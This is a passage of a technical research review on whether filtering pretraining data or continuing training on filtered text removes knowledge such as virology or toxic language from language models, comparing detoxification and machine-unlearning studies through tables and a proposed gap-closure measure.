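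A model can also work out answers from neighbouring subjects. Someone who knows that antibodies usually attach to the outside of a virus can reject an answer about proteins deep inside it without having read about that particular virus. Filters deliberately leave in general biology, so filtered models have seen material that supports such inferences. Both guessing and elimination are easier when the model can compare the four answers. The filtered model's score fell to 24% in the cloze test, where it can't compare them.

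Finally, some documents on the topic get past the filter. In testing, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list missed about 2% of them. Their classifier flagged 0.94% of the main training data, or nearly 4 million documents, as more likely than not to be on the topic. If that count is roughly right and the keyword list missed 2% of those documents too, almost 80,000 remained in the filtered data. This estimate is rough because the test set contained far more scientific papers than the web does.

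Even small amounts of text left in after filtering can matter. Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 learned basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. When they deliberately added errors to their own classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

A classifier's test scores don't always predict how well it will filter. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on artificial documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, did best, and a much smaller classifier trained for the task came close behind. Running Claude over the whole training corpus would have been too expensive, so they tried filtering with the small classifier and using Claude as a second check. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly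 better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, though filtering with the small classifier alone did work. Chen and colleagues suspect the test scores were a poor guide because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

Filtering with the small classifier lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. The reported 33% reduction compares how far each model scored above chance, which was 8.7 points for the unfiltered model and 5.8 for the filtered one. Because these distances are so small, moving the two scores by 0.4 points in opposite directions gives a reduction as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

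By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' filter produced a reduction of 42% on multiple choice and 105% on cloze, where the filtered model scored just below chance. Both percentages come from the same two models, so the difference is entirely due to the test.

A score at chance doesn't prove complete ignorance either, because cloze questions can miss knowledge that other questions detect. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, scores about the same as O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model on cloze (36%) but 9 points higher on multiple choice. A model trained further on filtered text could likewise fall to chance (25%) on cloze and still retain a good deal of virology knowledge.

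### A hundred thousand tokens or three hundred million

Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to match an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much text and still reported that their filtered models resisted relearning the filtered material.

The two groups measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi recorded when the filtered model reached the unfiltered model's loss on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The gap in loss was only 0.21 at the start, so the unfiltered model typically gave the correct next token about 1.23 times as much probability as the filtered one. A model can close that gap without learning much medicine, for instance by learning how abstracts are organised and how researchers report doses and statistics.

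The target also makes catching up easier, because it is the loss that the unfiltered model had without further training on research articles. Both models had trained on educational web pages, so the style of research articles was probably rather new to both. Only the filtered model then trained on such articles, so it could reach the target partly by learning things that the unfiltered model didn't know either.

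Glarou and Jaggi's results on medical questions support this explanation. For their three smaller models, they compared the loss on correct answers before the extra training with the loss once the model had caught up on articles. The table shows how far each filtered model was behind the unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Gap on medical answers before further training | Gap after catching up on articles |
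|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 224 million | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |

The models had learned to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, but they were still as far behind it as before on the answers to medical questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions, so the large difference between 100,000 and 305 million tokens is less surprising than it looks.

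The subjects also differ in breadth. Medicine comes up in ordinary writing about sport, food or family life, so a filter leaves many traces of it. Specialised virology is narrower, and many of the benchmark's questions depend on facts that few documents contain. A few pages on other medical subjects would teach a model how medical articles are written, but not those facts.

Scale probably explains less of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues' models had nearly seven times as many parameters as Glarou and Jaggi's largest and saw over 25 times as much text. But the number of tokens Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed to catch up fell slightly with size, from 130,000 to 100,000. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less additional training relative to their pretraining. Measuring the loss on virology papers in O'Brien and colleagues' models too would help show how much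 of the difference comes from the test.

Studies of continued training on filtered text should report the model's loss on both articles and answers. If only the loss on articles rises, the model may have become worse at predicting their style while retaining the facts.

### Does it matter when the intervention starts?

To make filtered models harder to retrain, Glarou and Jaggi interrupted pretraining every 50 steps for a single step that raised the loss on some of the removed medical documents. With these added steps, their largest model needed about twenty times as many tokens to catch up.

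They also varied when the extra steps began but kept the number of steps the same, so a later start meant shorter intervals between them. They adjusted the strength of the steps to keep the effect on general text roughly equal. The table gives the number of medical tokens needed to catch up as a multiple of the number for filtering alone.

| Parameters | Steps from the beginning | From 20% of pretraining | From 60% of pretraining |
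|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.11 | 6.78 |
| 521 million | 13.53 | not tested | 16.01 |

Starting at 60% gave the most resistance at every model size. The shorter intervals don't explain this, because when Glarou and Jaggi used them from the beginning in the smallest model, the multiple was only 2.77. But the late start did more damage to related knowledge. In the 521-million-parameter model, the gap on biology answers was 1.02 instead of 0.70. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

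The late change had at least as much effect as the early one, but this doesn't show that filtered continuation would work. The late steps used the medical documents directly to push the model away from them, whereas filtered continuation only leaves them out. Every model in the table had also trained on filtered text from the beginning, so there was little medical knowledge for the steps to remove.

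The same kind of step was far less effective after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to the finished filtered model with 521 million parameters, replacing the ordinary training between steps with a penalty to protect general abilities. The model then needed only 1.06 times as many tokens to catch up as it did with filtering alone. The ordinary training between steps may make the effect last, though the experiment doesn't isolate its role.

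Rathi and Radford's work is more direct evidence about leaving text out late. According to Glarou and Jaggi's summary, ignoring medical tokens only from partway through training suppressed medical ability less than ignoring them from the start. Filtered continuation is the extreme case of this delay, because the filter starts only after pretraining has finished.

### Gap closure

With an unfiltered model and a filtered-from-scratch model as the two ends of a scale, a researcher can say how far a continued model has moved from one towards the other:

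gap closure = (unfiltered − continued) / (unfiltered − filtered from scratch)

Each term is a score on the same test. A value of 0 means continued training did not change the score, and 1 means the model now scores like one that never saw the topic. A negative value means the model did better on the topic after continued training. The formula also works with losses, because both differences then change sign.

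Suppose someone continues training O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model on retained text, and its cloze score drops from 36.34% to 33.96%. The continued score is invented, and the other two are from the table above:

gap closure = (36.34 − 33.96) / (36.34 − 24.44) = 2.38 / 11.90 = 0.20

The continuation has produced a fifth of the effect of filtering from the start.

Chen and colleagues' measure would use chance as the lower end of the scale. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to know how much dangerous knowledge remains, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether continued training can replace filtering. If continued training exactly reproduced the effect of their own filter, their measure would give it 33%, even though its gap closure would be 1.

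The filtered-from-scratch model must be trained with the same filter, architecture and amount of training. A more lenient filter leaves a smaller gap, so the same drop in score would close a larger share of it.

Gap closure measures the model's output, so it can't distinguish erased knowledge from suppressed knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi took their largest filtered model and applied RMU, a method that trains a finished model to respond to medical text with meaningless internal activity. Its loss on medical articles rose to 4.05 above that of the unfiltered model. Filtering alone had produced a gap of 0.21, so the gap closure is about 19. Yet the model needed only about one and a half times as much medical text to catch up as it did after filtering alone. A gap closure far above 1 suggests that something other than missing knowledge is raising the loss.

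### Continuing on unfiltered text as well

Even a gap closure of 0.20 doesn't show that leaving out virology had any effect, because further training changes a model whatever the text contains. The learning rate usually rises again when training resumes, which can disturb what the model already knows, and the new text can teach it things that help with virology questions. Comparing the continued model with its own starting point mixes these effects with the filter's effect.

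The remedy is to train a control model from the same starting point, with the same learning rates and number of tokens, on unfiltered text. The two runs should share as many documents as possible. The filtered run has another document of about the same length in place of each virology document in the control. Any consistent difference between the two models should come from the missing text.

In the example, the control could change the conclusion in either direction. The scores for both continuations are again invented.

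| | Control falls | Control rises |
|---|---|---|
| Score before continuation | 36.34% | 36.34% |
| After continuation on unfiltered text | 35.15% | 37.53% |
| After continuation on retained text | 33.96% | 33.96% |
| Gap closure of the filtered continuation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gap closure of the control | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Difference, due to the filter | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If the control's score also falls, half of the apparent effect has nothing to do with the filter. If the control's score rises, the simple comparison underestimates the filter's effect, because it leaves out the improvement that the same amount of ordinary training would have brought. Much of the difference between the two models is then virology that the filtered model never learned during the continued training, and only its drop below its starting score could reflect lost knowledge.

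Ideally, the researcher would also continue training the filtered-from-scratch model on the same retained text. All three models would then have had the same extra training, and the researcher could check whether the filtered-from-scratch model's score, which sets the lower end of the scale, moves too.

Effects this small are easy to confuse with noise. In the first case, the two continued models differ by 1.19 points, or about 13 of the 1,076 cloze questions. If the errors in the two scores were independent, random selection of questions alone would give that difference a standard error of about 2 points, or 0.17 in gap closure. The real error is probably smaller, since both models start from the same weights and answer the same questions. The gap is smaller on multiple choice, so the same amount of noise changes gap closure more. O'Brien and colleagues give scores between 42.97% and 43.55%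 for the same unfiltered model in different parts of their paper, a difference of five questions, or 8% of the gap.

The loss on correct answers is a better measure for such small effects, because it changes with the model's confidence even when its answer stays the same. Glarou and Jaggi also averaged this loss over four checkpoints from the last tenth of training to reduce random variation. Repeating both continuations with the documents in a different order would show how much the difference varies between runs.

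All of this can be done without training a new model from scratch, because O'Brien and colleagues have published their unfiltered and filtered models and the code for their filter. At the rate of their original runs, training three models for another billion tokens each would take about 85 hours on a single H100 chip.

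## Continuing training on non-toxic text

The earliest trials of continued training on filtered text dealt with toxic language. Language models trained on web text sometimes write insults, slurs and threats, and from 2020 onwards several groups tried to reduce this by training pretrained models a little further on non-toxic text. Their models are small and old, but most of the groups used the same benchmark, and one also trained models from scratch on filtered text, so the two methods can be compared.

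### GPT-2 and the cleanest 2% of web text

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the *RealToxicityPrompts* benchmark from about 100,000 sentences of web text. They cut each sentence in half and had language models continue the first half, which served as the prompt. They scored the results with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Text that scores 0.5 or more counts as toxic. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic by this measure, and about 77,000 are not.

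For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 is toxic. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. Both measure worst cases, so a model can do badly on them even if most of its output is harmless. GPT-2 has a toxicity probability of 33% without a prompt, which corresponds to only about 1.6% of single samples being toxic, since 1 − 0.984²⁵ ≈ 0.33.

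Gehman and colleagues continued training the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, a public imitation of the data OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. They made three passes over this subset of about 150,000 documents. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) later used the same method in *DExperts* and counted 63 million tokens in the filtered text, so three passes come to about 190 million.

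For comparison, Gehman and colleagues trained a second copy of GPT-2 on the most toxic 2% and a third on a random sample. They put a toxic or non-toxic label at the start of each document in the random sample, and put the non-toxic label before every prompt when testing the third copy. The table gives the toxicity probability, with the expected maximum toxicity in brackets.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
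|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 33% (0.44) | 48% (0.51) | 88% (0.75) |
| Continued on the least toxic documents | 9% (0.30) | 23% (0.37) | 59% (0.57) |
| Continued on labelled random documents | 26% (0.42) | 44% (0.49) | 84% (0.73) |
| Continued on the most toxic documents | 93% (0.80) | 77% (0.69) | 96% (0.85) |

The random sample works as a rough control. It contained the usual share of toxic text, and the non-toxic label should have lowered toxicity if it had any effect. But the toxicity probability fell by only 4 to 7 points, compared with 24 to 29 points after training on the clean documents, so further training by itself explains little of the improvement.

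The selection was much stricter than a toxicity filter would be. Only 2.1% of OpenWebText documents score 0.5 or more, so filtering out toxic documents would have kept nearly 98% of the corpus. Gehman and colleagues kept only 2%, with scores no higher than 0.032. Training on these documents therefore adds a lot of unusually mild prose as well as excluding toxic text.

Continued training on all the non-toxic text would probably have had a much smaller effect. In GPT-2's training text, 4.3% of the documents were toxic. By the earlier calculation for a rare topic, continued training on the other 95.7% would raise the loss on toxic text only about 1/22 as fast as training on toxic text would lower it. Gehman and colleagues did not try this version, which is closer to continued training on filtered text.

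Training on the clean documents did little harm to the model's general ability. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 18.04 to 18.57 on held-out web text, so the loss rose by about 0.03.

### Toxicity that survives a toxic prompt

Continued training helped least, in relative terms, when the prompt was toxic. The model trained on the cleanest documents still produced something toxic for 59% of those prompts. Gehman and colleagues asked whether a language model can ever fully forget the toxic text from its pretraining. They suggested it may have memorised some of that text, or that toxic examples are more salient and therefore harder to unlearn.

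The pattern looks like suppression. A toxic prompt may be a context where the old predictions still apply, as the earlier part of a sequence was in Luo and colleagues' artificial grammar.

But a toxic prompt also supplies hostile words and a hostile tone. A model that has learned to match the style of its prompt can continue in that tone, or repeat an insult from the prompt, without having retained anything from a toxic document. Some of the 59% would then appear even in a model that had never seen toxic text. To find out how much, we need models trained from scratch on filtered text.

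### The same benchmark after filtering from scratch

For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained such models on C4, a large collection of web pages. They removed every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents respectively. Each model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained for about five days on 128 of Google's TPU cores.

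The smallest GPT-2 has less than a tenth as many parameters. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) applied Gehman and colleagues' recipe to a model closer in size, with 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives toxicity probabilities from all three papers.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
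|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| The same, continued on clean text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.3 billion | not given | 51% | 90% |
| The same, continued on clean text | not given | 33% | 79% |
| Welbl and colleagues, 1.4 billion, unfiltered | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| From scratch, threshold 0.2 | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| From scratch, threshold 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 56% |
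| From scratch, threshold 0.05 | 4% | 17% | 41% |

The model trained on the most strictly filtered data still had a toxicity probability of 41% under toxic prompts. Its training data may have included a little toxic text that Perspective missed, but it was very clean by that classifier's standard. Most of GPT-2's remaining 59% is therefore not evidence that it kept anything from its pretraining.

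The models differ in corpus, architecture and length of training, so we can't calculate a proper gap closure. As a rough substitute, we divide the drop from continuation by the drop from the strictest filter. For the small GPT-2, this gives 25/27, or 0.93, with non-toxic prompts and 29/46, or 0.63, with toxic ones. For the model with 1.3 billion parameters, it gives 18/27, or 0.67, with non-toxic prompts and 11/46, or 0.24, with toxic ones.

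In models of nearly equal size, continuation had about two-thirds of the effect of filtering from scratch when the prompt was innocuous, but only a quarter when it was toxic. Suppression would produce this difference, but so might too short a continuation. The comparison is also loose because Perspective's scores change as its developers update it, and because C4 had already been filtered for offensive words, so only 0.6% of its documents were toxic before any further filtering. That low starting toxicity probably explains why Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model was so much less toxic than GPT-2 when neither was given a prompt.

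Perspective also overstates how toxic the filtered models are. Welbl and colleagues had people rate continuations that scored above 0.75, and the raters judged most of those from strongly detoxified models harmless. If false positives are less common among the models given continued training, filtering the pretraining data has a larger advantage than the table shows.

Welbl and colleagues also measured the loss on toxic documents, which is closer to a test of knowledge. With the strictest filter, the loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.90 on the most toxic, so on the most toxic text the model typically gave the correct next token about 40% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. With the most lenient filter, the increases were 0.03 and 0.54. Gehman and colleagues reported their continued model's perplexity only on ordinary web text, where it rose by 2.9%,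 and on the non-toxic part of that text, where it rose by 2.7%. We therefore don't know whether their model became worse at predicting toxic text or just less likely to start writing it.

A model trained from scratch on filtered text can still recognise toxicity. Welbl and colleagues trained a simple toxicity classifier on each model's internal activity. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73 for the most strictly filtered model and 0.78 for the unfiltered one. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a continued model has kept its knowledge, as with medical text in Rathi and Radford's models.

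Continued training preserved general ability better than filtering the pretraining data did. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter removed so much text that the resulting model predicted C4 only about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. After continued training, Wang and colleagues' model scored 54.7% on nine ordinary tasks, up from 54.3%, and its perplexity rose only from 10.18 to 10.40. The model had already learned from the full corpus, and it lost little of that during the short continuation.

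### Absence of toxic text is not enough

The absence of toxic text doesn't by itself explain why continued training reduces toxicity, because some inoffensive text works much better than others. When Wang and colleagues continued training the same model on online comments that people had marked as non-toxic, its toxicity probability over all prompts rose slightly, from 59% to 61%. Training on the cleanest web documents lowered it to 43%.

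Liu and colleagues found a smaller contrast in GPT-2 Large. Training on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 52% to 46%, while Gehman and colleagues' recipe lowered it to 36%. A likely reason is that people post comments during arguments, so even the civil ones resemble abuse in subject and tone more than the mildest web pages do.

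Wang and colleagues got their best results from continued training on text that the model itself had generated. They generated 100,000 documents, kept the less toxic half and trained the model on those. This lowered the toxicity probability to 38%, with only a third as many documents as the web corpus. It fell to 37% when they prompted the model with openings that tended to lead to harmless text. A model's own output can give it hardly any new information about the world, so the training must mainly have changed how often the model produced each kind of continuation it could already write.

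Model size made little difference to toxicity before the continued training. Wang and colleagues compared five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same corpus, and each had a toxicity probability of 57% to 59%. But the larger models were harder to detoxify. Continued training on the self-generated text removed 37% of toxic outputs from the model with 8.3 billion parameters and 27% from the largest.

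The amount of text also matters, which can mislead a researcher comparing filters. In *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, Park and Rudzicz (2022) continued training the small GPT-2 on the least toxic 2% or 5% of a sample of OpenWebText. They tested it on the 1,225 prompts that had led all five unmodified models in Gehman and colleagues' study to produce highly toxic text. The original GPT-2 produced toxic text for 38.9% of these prompts. This fell to 16.5% after training on the least toxic 2% and to 11.2% after training on the least toxic 5%.

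The looser filter led to less toxicity, whereas in Welbl and colleagues' models stricter filters generally did. Park and Rudzicz trained on each corpus three times, and the looser filter's corpus held two and a half times as much text, so that model had more training. Someone who used continued training to rank these two filters without keeping the number of tokens equal could easily get the order wrong.

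### Lower toxicity with the knowledge untouched

DExperts, Liu and colleagues' own method, leaves the original model's weights alone. They trained two further copies of GPT-2, one on non-toxic comments and one on toxic comments. Each time the original model is about to choose a token, the method adjusts the scores it gives to the possible tokens:

adjusted score = original score + α × (non-toxic model's score − toxic model's score)

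The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and Liu and colleagues used 2. The adjustment makes a word less likely if the toxic model gives it a higher probability than the non-toxic model does. On non-toxic prompts, this lowered the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large from 52% to 13%, compared with 36% with continued training.

The original model's weights were unchanged, so they still held everything it had learned from toxic text. A method that erases nothing can therefore improve the benchmark score more than one that was supposed to make the model forget, which means the scores don't measure erasure.

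When Wang and colleagues applied DExperts to their model with 1.3 billion parameters, the toxicity probability fell from 59% to 18%, but accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 8.1 points. Park and Rudzicz combined the two approaches by taking the model they had continued training on the least toxic 5% and lowering the probability of words to which another copy of GPT-2, trained on the most toxic 2%, assigned high probability. Toxic text then followed 5.75% of the hardest prompts instead of 11.2%, so the continued model had still been assigning such words considerable probability.

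### Text designed to reduce toxicity

Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, used a similar contrast between two models to produce training text. They first trained GPT-2 XL on about 25,000 examples of hate speech. Then they generated text that the original model found much more likely than the toxic one did, according to the score

s(x) = log p_original(x) − log p_toxic(x)

For small changes in the weights, this is approximately

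s(x) ≈ −(toxic weights − original weights) · gradient of log p_original(x)

A training step on high-scoring text moves the weights away from the toxic model, because the text's gradient points that way. Ordinary retained text moves the weights away from the target topic only weakly and by accident, while this procedure searches for text that does so strongly. The procedure also needs toxic text to find the direction. In both respects, it is more like the steps that Glarou and Jaggi added to pretraining than like continued training on filtered text.

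Lu and colleagues then trained three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on this one set of text. They tested the models on ToxiGen, a dataset of statements that disparage social groups mostly without swear words. They used a different classifier, so these percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones. The table shows toxicity probabilities for prompts about disabled people, who did not feature in the hate speech, and scores on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. The middle column is for models trained on ordinary GPT-2 XL samples that were not selected for low toxicity.

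| Model | Original | After ordinary GPT-2 samples | After the designed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, toxicity | 82% | 59% | 17% |
| OPT-6.7B, MMLU | 34.4% | 34.2% | 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B, toxicity | 53% | 40% | 27% |
| Falcon-7B, MMLU | 39.3% | 34.5% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, toxicity | 49% | 47% | 26% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 41.7% | 37.8% | 36.3% |

The designed text reduced toxicity in all three models, even though Lu and colleagues had made it with a much smaller model. But unselected samples from GPT-2 (middle column) also reduced toxicity in OPT and Falcon, so not all of the improvement in those two models came from the selection. GPT-2's output is mostly bland, and training on bland text makes other models' output blander.

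Exam scores also fell, and in Falcon and LLaMA2 most of that drop also appeared after training on ordinary GPT-2 samples. LLaMA2 lost about a third of its margin over random guessing on an exam unrelated to toxicity. If someone used this kind of training to remove virology knowledge and tested only virology questions, they could mistake the same loss for targeted forgetting.

The table shows results for the higher of two learning rates. At one-fifth of that rate, the designed text lowered toxicity only to 56%, 39% and 45%, close to the figures for ordinary samples. The higher rate also made the output more repetitive. For LLaMA2, the measure of distinct word pairs fell from 0.42 to 0.24.

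### Dialects and minority topics

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, describe continued training as an attempt "to erase an LM's knowledge of toxicity via catastrophic forgetting". They trained GPT-2 Medium on non-toxic comments and then measured its perplexity on tweets. Perplexity rose substantially on toxic tweets and less on ordinary ones, but it also rose disproportionately on harmless tweets that were in African American English or contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Three other detoxification methods similarly degraded the text the models wrote in response to African American English, and stronger detoxification widened the gap.

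Xu and colleagues tested how this affected the models' writing by giving them the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English and of 50 equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English. Crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. Continued training was the only method that didn't make the text less fluent overall. But for prompts in African American English, every method made the model more likely to go off topic. In one example, a model continued a tweet about confronting a man who had insulted a woman with a remark about a dress and being in one's sixties.

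The cause is the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions the minorities it targets. Text labeled non-toxic therefore contains too little of the dialect and too few mentions of minorities. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model forgets the dialect along with the toxicity. They found that it became worse at predicting the dialect, but this could equally mean that the model suppresses the dialect without forgetting it. They also point out that some of this decline came from moving between comments and tweets.

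Welbl and colleagues found the same harm in models trained from scratch. Only 0.07% of the documents in C4 were in African American English, and their unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in the dialect, compared with 4.77 on tweets in White-Aligned English. Filtering widened this difference. It also raised the loss more on text about actresses than on text about actors, though the two losses had been almost equal before. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

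The bias also distorts the measurement of toxicity. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that Perspective classified as toxic. That model's automatic toxicity scores were higher after prompts in African American English (22%) than in White-Aligned English (14%), but human raters found similar levels of toxicity after both.

Filtering harmed the same groups of people in continued training as in training from scratch, even though the two research teams used different models and labels. A continuation run that needs little compute could therefore be a useful warning that a filter removes harmless text about some group. It would be less useful for judging how serious the damage will be.

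### Is toxicity like virology?

These results fit well with O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that toxicity can emerge without coming from any particular document. Training on self-generated text reduces toxicity without teaching the model anything new, and DExperts reduces it without changing the model. Models trained from scratch on filtered data still write toxic text when the prompt leads toward it. These findings are easier to understand if the benchmark mostly measures a tendency to write toxic text rather than knowledge.

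Toxicity also involves facts that a model has to learn, such as what a slur means and which group it insults. Welbl and colleagues found that loss on toxic documents increased by 0.90, which suggests that strict filtering removes some of this knowledge. The benchmark doesn't test this knowledge. A detoxified model may still know what a slur means, as people who never use it often do.

Removing knowledge also has a stricter standard of success than reducing toxicity. In the small GPT-2, continued training on non-toxic text reduced the share of unprompted samples that were toxic from about 1.6% to 0.4%. That fourfold reduction is useful to a company that wants fewer complaints. Suppose continued training also reduced the probability that a model answers "rodents" when asked which animals carry hantaviruses from 0.8 to 0.2. "Rodents" could still be the most likely answer, and the model would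 then still get the question right.

The method also doesn't transfer easily to removing knowledge of virology. Training on non-toxic text gives a model other things to write where it might have written an insult, but few texts without virology contain an alternative answer to the question about hantaviruses. A developer who copied Gehman and colleagues would keep the 2% of documents least like virology, and because those documents overlap so little with the subject, training on them should hardly change what the model knows about viruses.

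## Training on retained data only in unlearning benchmarks

The detoxification experiments mostly tested a tendency, but filtered continuation would also have to work on facts. Researchers have run experiments on facts in machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. Much of the interest comes from privacy law, because people in the European Union can demand the deletion of their data, and retraining a large model after every request would be too expensive.

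In an unlearning experiment, the forget set holds the examples the model should forget, and the retain set holds the rest of the training data. The original model is trained on both sets, and the reference model only on the retain set. A method succeeds if it brings the original model close to the reference. Most methods use the forget set, for example by training the model to increase its loss on those examples. Many researchers also run a simple baseline that ignores the forget set and trains the original model a little longer on the retain set. This baseline is filtered continuation on a small scale, with the forget set in place of the virology documents and the retain set in place of the filtered corpus.

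### Fictional actors

In *FAME*, Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write biographies of 1,000 actors and directors, 200 in each of five languages, and turned each biography into 20 questions with answers. The people are fictional, so no model could have learned about them in pretraining. The researchers trained two open models from Meta, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on this material and then gave each one more pass over the retain set. For the reference, they trained a fresh copy of the same Llama model on the retain set alone.

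They split the data in two ways. In the first, the forget set contains everything about certain people. In the second, it contains some facts about a person, and the retain set contains other facts about the same person.

The scores below range from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences an answer shares with the correct one. The reference model still scores about 30 on the forget set because its answers can match the correct wording even when the fact is wrong. For example, when asked for the birth date of the fictional Monica Hughes, it produced the expected sentence with the wrong date. Gap closure is again 0 if the score doesn't change and 1 if it equals the reference model's.

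| Model and forget set | Forget set: before | After extra epoch | Reference | Gap closure | Retain set: before | After extra epoch | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, whole people | 79.5 | 81.7 | 29.2 | −0.04 | 80.5 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| 1 billion, single facts | 79.5 | 85.5 | 31.3 | −0.12 | 79.1 | 84.7 | 83.6 |
| 3 billion, whole people | 49.2 | 43.3 | 29.2 | 0.30 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
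| 3 billion, single facts | 47.6 | 39.5 | 29.6 | 0.45 | 47.3 | 47.8 | 50.6 |

The smaller model got better at the questions it was supposed to forget. The rise in its retain score shows that it had not finished learning the material, and another pass over similar questions helped with both sets. In the single-fact version, its score also rose from 31.2 to 47.4 on test questions about facts it had never trained on, so at least part of the improvement must come from something other than memory of the forget set.

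The retain score can stand in for the missing control run. The smaller model's score rose by about 12 points on the people in the retain set but by only 2 on the forgotten people. If the model had trained for another epoch on everything, its score on the forgotten people would probably have risen by about 12 points too. So leaving them out prevented about 10 points of improvement, or a fifth of the gap, but it didn't remove anything the model could already do.

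The larger model did lose some of the answers, but its size may not be the reason. Savelli and colleagues trained it for ten epochs instead of five, and it had still learned the material much less well. It was only 20 points from the reference, so a drop of 6 points counts as 0.30. The figure of 0.45 is doubtful because they report exactly the same four scores for a different method in that setting, which may be a copying error.

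They also ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a model has trained on a given text. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing. For the larger model and whole people, the attack scored 0.903 before the extra epoch, 0.869 after it and 0.507 on the reference. The gap closure by this measure is only 0.09, so the extra epoch changed the model's answers more than it reduced the detectable traces of its training.

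Another method in the comparison used the same retain data but also raised the loss on the forget set. In the smaller model, this lowered the forget score for whole people to 63.8 and left the retain score at 91.1. The retain data alone had provided no training signal to lower the forget score.

### Authors, abstracts and news

TOFU (Maini et al., 2024) contains 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports the retain-only baseline on TOFU and on 8,000 scientific abstracts. Each forget set had 400 items, a tenth of TOFU and a twentieth of the abstracts. The models were Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Alibaba's open model Qwen3 with 8 billion. The score is the share of the correct text's words that the model's output reproduces in the same order.

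| Data and model | Forget set: before | After retain-only training | Reference | Gap closure | Retain set: before | After retain-only training | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama 2 | 0.908 | 0.772 | 0.381 | 0.26 | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.917 |
| TOFU, Qwen3 | 0.848 | 0.727 | 0.375 | 0.26 | 0.808 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Abstracts, Llama 2 | 0.825 | 0.646 | 0.172 | 0.27 | 0.895 | 0.763 | 0.908 |
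| Abstracts, Qwen3 | 0.779 | 0.494 | 0.170 | 0.47 | 0.835 | 0.582 | 0.846 |

On TOFU, Llama 2 and Qwen3 moved about a quarter of the way to the reference, and their retain scores hardly changed. This is the clearest case of selective forgetting from training on retained data alone, though Llama 2 still reproduced 77% of the words in the answers and Qwen3 reproduced 73%.

The models, especially Qwen3, seem to forget more of the abstracts, but they also forgot much of the text they were still training on. Qwen3's score fell by 0.285 on the forget set and by 0.253 on the retain set. If we attribute the retain-set drop to further training itself, leaving out the forget set accounts for only 0.032, or 5% of the gap, compared with 7% for Llama 2. The extra training probably disrupted word-for-word recall of abstracts in general.

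Retain-only scores are harder to find for MUSE, another widely used benchmark, although its design would suit the test. According to *Unilogit* (2025), its news version consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, which Llama 2 can't have seen in pretraining. The forget set has 3,554 passages and the retain set has 3,555. MUSE tests separately whether a model can continue a forgotten article word for word and whether it can answer questions about the article's content. A model might well lose the first ability long before the second, and the single score for the scientific abstracts can't show this.

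### What the reference can do without the forget set

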